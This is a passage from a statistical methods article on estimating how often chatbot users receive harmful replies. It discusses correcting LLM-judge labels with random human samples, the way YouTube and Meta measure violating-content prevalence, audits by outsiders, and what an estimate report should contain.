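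$$\hat\theta = \lambda \times (\text{average prediction for everyone}) + \text{average of }(y - \lambda \times \text{prediction})\text{ among labelled users}$$

The original version sets $\lambda = 1$, and Farahat applied this kind of correction to the job adverts. In the example service, the judge flags 1.39% of users. The random sample would show that this is 0.95 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate would be 0.44%.

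When the harm is rare, however, this version can be less precise than using the labels alone. Even a judge with a specificity of 0.99 makes more mistakes than there are harmed users, and those mistakes add variance to the correction. With 20,000 labels, the standard error would be 0.072 percentage points, compared with 0.047 for the labels alone. Choosing $\lambda$ to minimise the variance avoids this problem. The best value here is 0.28, which lowers the standard error to 0.040 percentage points, the same as using about 26,800 labels without the predictions.

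Krsteski and colleagues also found modest gains when they used language models to predict people's survey answers. The predictions alone were off by 24% to 86% on average, depending on how they were made. Correcting them with 100 human answers reduced the average error to about 5% or less, but the effective sample size was at most 14% larger than with the human answers alone.

**Design-based supervised learning.** Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allow some units to have a higher chance of being labelled than others. They replace each user's outcome with

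$$\tilde y_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the predicted chance of harm and $R_i$ is 1 if someone labelled the user and 0 otherwise. For an unlabelled user, the formula returns the prediction. For a labelled one, it adds the prediction's error, multiplied by the number of users that label represents. The average of $\tilde y_i$ over all users is the estimated harm rate.

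The correction matters even when the predictions are fairly accurate. In one of Egami and colleagues' simulations, treating labels that were 90% accurate as correct produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

These two methods correct a model's mistakes but not the bias from an unknown selection process. Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled units come from the same population. Egami and colleagues assume that every unit has a known, non-zero chance of being labelled, which rules out cases where the analyst can't yet reach the target documents. Labels from donated chats meet neither condition. The analyst can still train the classifier on donated chats, then correct its errors using labels from the random sample. Unrepresentative training chats may make the classifier less accurate and the interval wider,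 but the estimate remains unbiased in large samples.

A newer method selects items for people to label as results come in. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests it by estimating the share of news headlines that contain misinformation, using three cheap LLM judges. The method needed 616 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best alternative. The interval remains valid however often the analyst checks it, so labelling can stop as soon as it is narrow enough. But 55% of these headlines contained misinformation, and the reduction in labels could be quite different for a harm that affects one user in 200.

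A joint statistical model can also use the skewed and random samples together. *Bayesian Predictive Inference When Integrating a Non-probability Sample and a Probability Sample* (Nandram and Rao, 2023) reduces the skewed sample's influence by raising its likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. At 0 the model ignores that sample, and at 1 it counts every person fully. The model assumes that the outcome depends on people's attributes in the same way in both samples, after weighting for who took part. This assumption fails if harm itself affects who enters a log.

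Kawano and colleagues tested several joint models in their simulation of public health coverage in California. They added a random sample of about 7,300 people to the skewed sample of 74,000. The table gives the typical error in percentage points across the 281 areas, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

| Method | Favourable selection | Typical | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
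| Random sample alone | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Both, weighted by age, race and sex | 3.3 | 5.4 | 16.8 |
| Both, weighted by these and the outcome | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Both, skewed sample discounted | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

The discounted model reduced the skewed sample's influence when the two samples disagreed, so in the extreme case it did about as well as the random sample alone. The most accurate method estimated how a person's health coverage affected their chance of being in the skewed sample, which is close to estimating $k$. It assumes this effect is the same in every area. In the extreme case, its 95% intervals were still too narrow and contained the true value 77% of the time.

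The skewed sample helped here because the random sample had only about 26 people per area. A chatbot provider estimating a separate rate for each country would have the same problem. Spread across 50 countries, the 88 harmed users in the example's random sample would average fewer than two per country, while a log with $k = 3$ would contain about 780 harmed users. If $k$ were the same in every country, a joint model could use the log to estimate differences between countries and the random sample to estimate the overall level. For the overall rate alone, the random sample is usually enough.

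### How social media companies measure violating content

YouTube and Meta have published rates from random samples for years. YouTube's *violative view rate* is the share of video views that go to videos breaking its rules. Staff review a sample of viewed videos, and YouTube reports a 95% interval that doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. The rate excludes spam and live broadcasts. In April 2021, YouTube (2021) reported a rate of 0.16% to 0.18%, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017.

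Meta calls its equivalent *prevalence*. It samples views of posts and has at least two people review each one, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives these shares of views:

| Content | Late 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |
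| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |

Meta attributes the increases to real-world events and the decrease to language models that helped it find more violations. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had announced in March that the next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence. Some of the changes could therefore come from the new measurement method.

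Changes in measurement and in content rules have both moved published rates before. Nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed this to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. An earlier apparent increase also came from improved measurement, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that actual views of such content had not risen. YouTube says that its stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised its violative view rate in 2025.

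For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit, such as "at most 0.05%" for suicide and self-injury in late 2021. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) defines such a limit as the lowest value that has at least a 97.5% probability of being above the true rate. Similarly, a chatbot provider that found no harm among 20,000 randomly chosen users could report with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 0.015%.

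Ernst & Young audited Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021. Its opinion, published in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), is that Meta calculated the figures according to its stated criteria and had suitable controls. The auditors gave no opinion on whether Meta labelled content correctly. They also did not examine the appendix where Meta describes its sampling and says that its measurements cover the parts of its services that account for more than 90% of views. An audit of this kind would miss a judge's labelling errors, so the auditors of a chatbot's harm rate would also need to relabel some of the sample.

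These companies' rates don't measure how many people saw the violating content, so they are a closer precedent for a conversation rate than for a user rate. But they show that companies can routinely repeat random audits. Dobi and colleagues give a reason not to replace these audits with user complaints: at Pinterest, prevalence is only weakly correlated with the number of confirmed user reports.

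### What outsiders can do

Researchers without access to a provider's records can ask members of a *probability panel* to donate their chats. Its organisers recruit people by drawing home addresses at random, so volunteers can't sign themselves up. Most people still decline. Sen and Lahiri describe three American panels in which only 3% to 7% of the people originally sampled ended up answering a given survey. Yet the panels' estimates were close to official figures, while surveys of volunteers had large errors for some groups. People's decisions about joining a general survey panel probably have little to do with what a chatbot said to them, but their decisions about donating chats may have a lot to do with it.

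Such a panel is also too small to measure rare harms. Suppose 2,000 of its 5,000 members use the example service each week and a quarter of them donate. The 500 donors would include about two harmed users, which is compatible with a rate from 0.05% to 1.4%. For a harm that affects 20% of users, the margin of error would be only 3.5 percentage points.

These intervals don't account for the 1,500 people who refused. Suppose 0.44% of donors had received a harmful output. If the rate among those who refused were three times as high, the overall rate would be 1.1%, and if it were a third as high, the overall rate would be 0.22%. Weighting the donors to match the refusers' ages and survey answers wouldn't show which overall rate is right.

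Alternatively, a provider could apply the outsiders' rubric to a random sample of its users. If it couldn't read the conversations of 5% of the sampled users, for instance because those conversations had been deleted, the overall rate would be between 0.43% and 0.48% under the same assumptions. The outsiders could take four steps to make the result easier to trust.

1. Publish the rubric and the judge's instructions before anyone sees a result.
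2. Ask the provider to fix its list of active users first, then supply the random numbers that select the sample. The provider then can't choose favourable users.
3. Collect the number of users drawn, unreadable and harmed in each cell. No conversations have to leave the company.
4. Have independent reviewers relabel a random part of the sample on the provider's premises, including users the judge did not flag.

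The last step means that strangers read private conversations without the users' permission. Asking for permission would bring back the problem of refusals, though the provider could at least count them and compare the judge's flags for users who agreed and users who refused. The outsiders also have to trust that the provider's list of users is complete, unless an auditor can check it.

### What to report with an estimate

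The main result can be short. For the example service, it could read: "In the study week, 0.44% of active users (95% interval 0.35% to 0.53%) received at least one reply that was harmful under our rubric. Reviewers found 88 such users among 20,000 drawn at random." Readers also need enough detail to check it:

1. **Population.** State the unit of counting, the dates, the chatbot's model version, and the number of users or conversations excluded for each reason.
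2. **Rubric.** Publish the full text with borderline examples, and say how much of the conversation and the user's history the annotators saw.
3. **Selection.** For a random sample, give each group's chance of selection and the number of selected units that nobody could read. For any other log, list each step from user to log and say which steps came after the chatbot's reply.
4. **Raw counts.** Give the number of labelled and harmful units in each cell before weighting, along with the largest weight and the share of harmful units that came from the most affected users.
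5. **Labelling.** Report the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each cell, the number of human labels behind them, and how often the human reviewers agreed.
6. **Weighting.** Name the source and date of the population shares. If the analyst inferred any attributes, include the misclassification matrix and say who supplied the true values.
7. **Each stage of the estimate.** Show the raw rate, the rate after correcting the labels, and the rate after weighting, so that readers can see which adjustment changed the result most.
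8. **Uncertainty.** Give an interval that covers sampling, labelling and inferred attributes, and treats each user's conversations as a group. Unless the sample is random, add the rates implied by a stated range of $k$ and the value of $k$ that would change the main conclusion.
9. **Changes since the last estimate.** If the rubric, judge or reviewers' training has changed, apply the old and new versions to the same sample and publish both rates.
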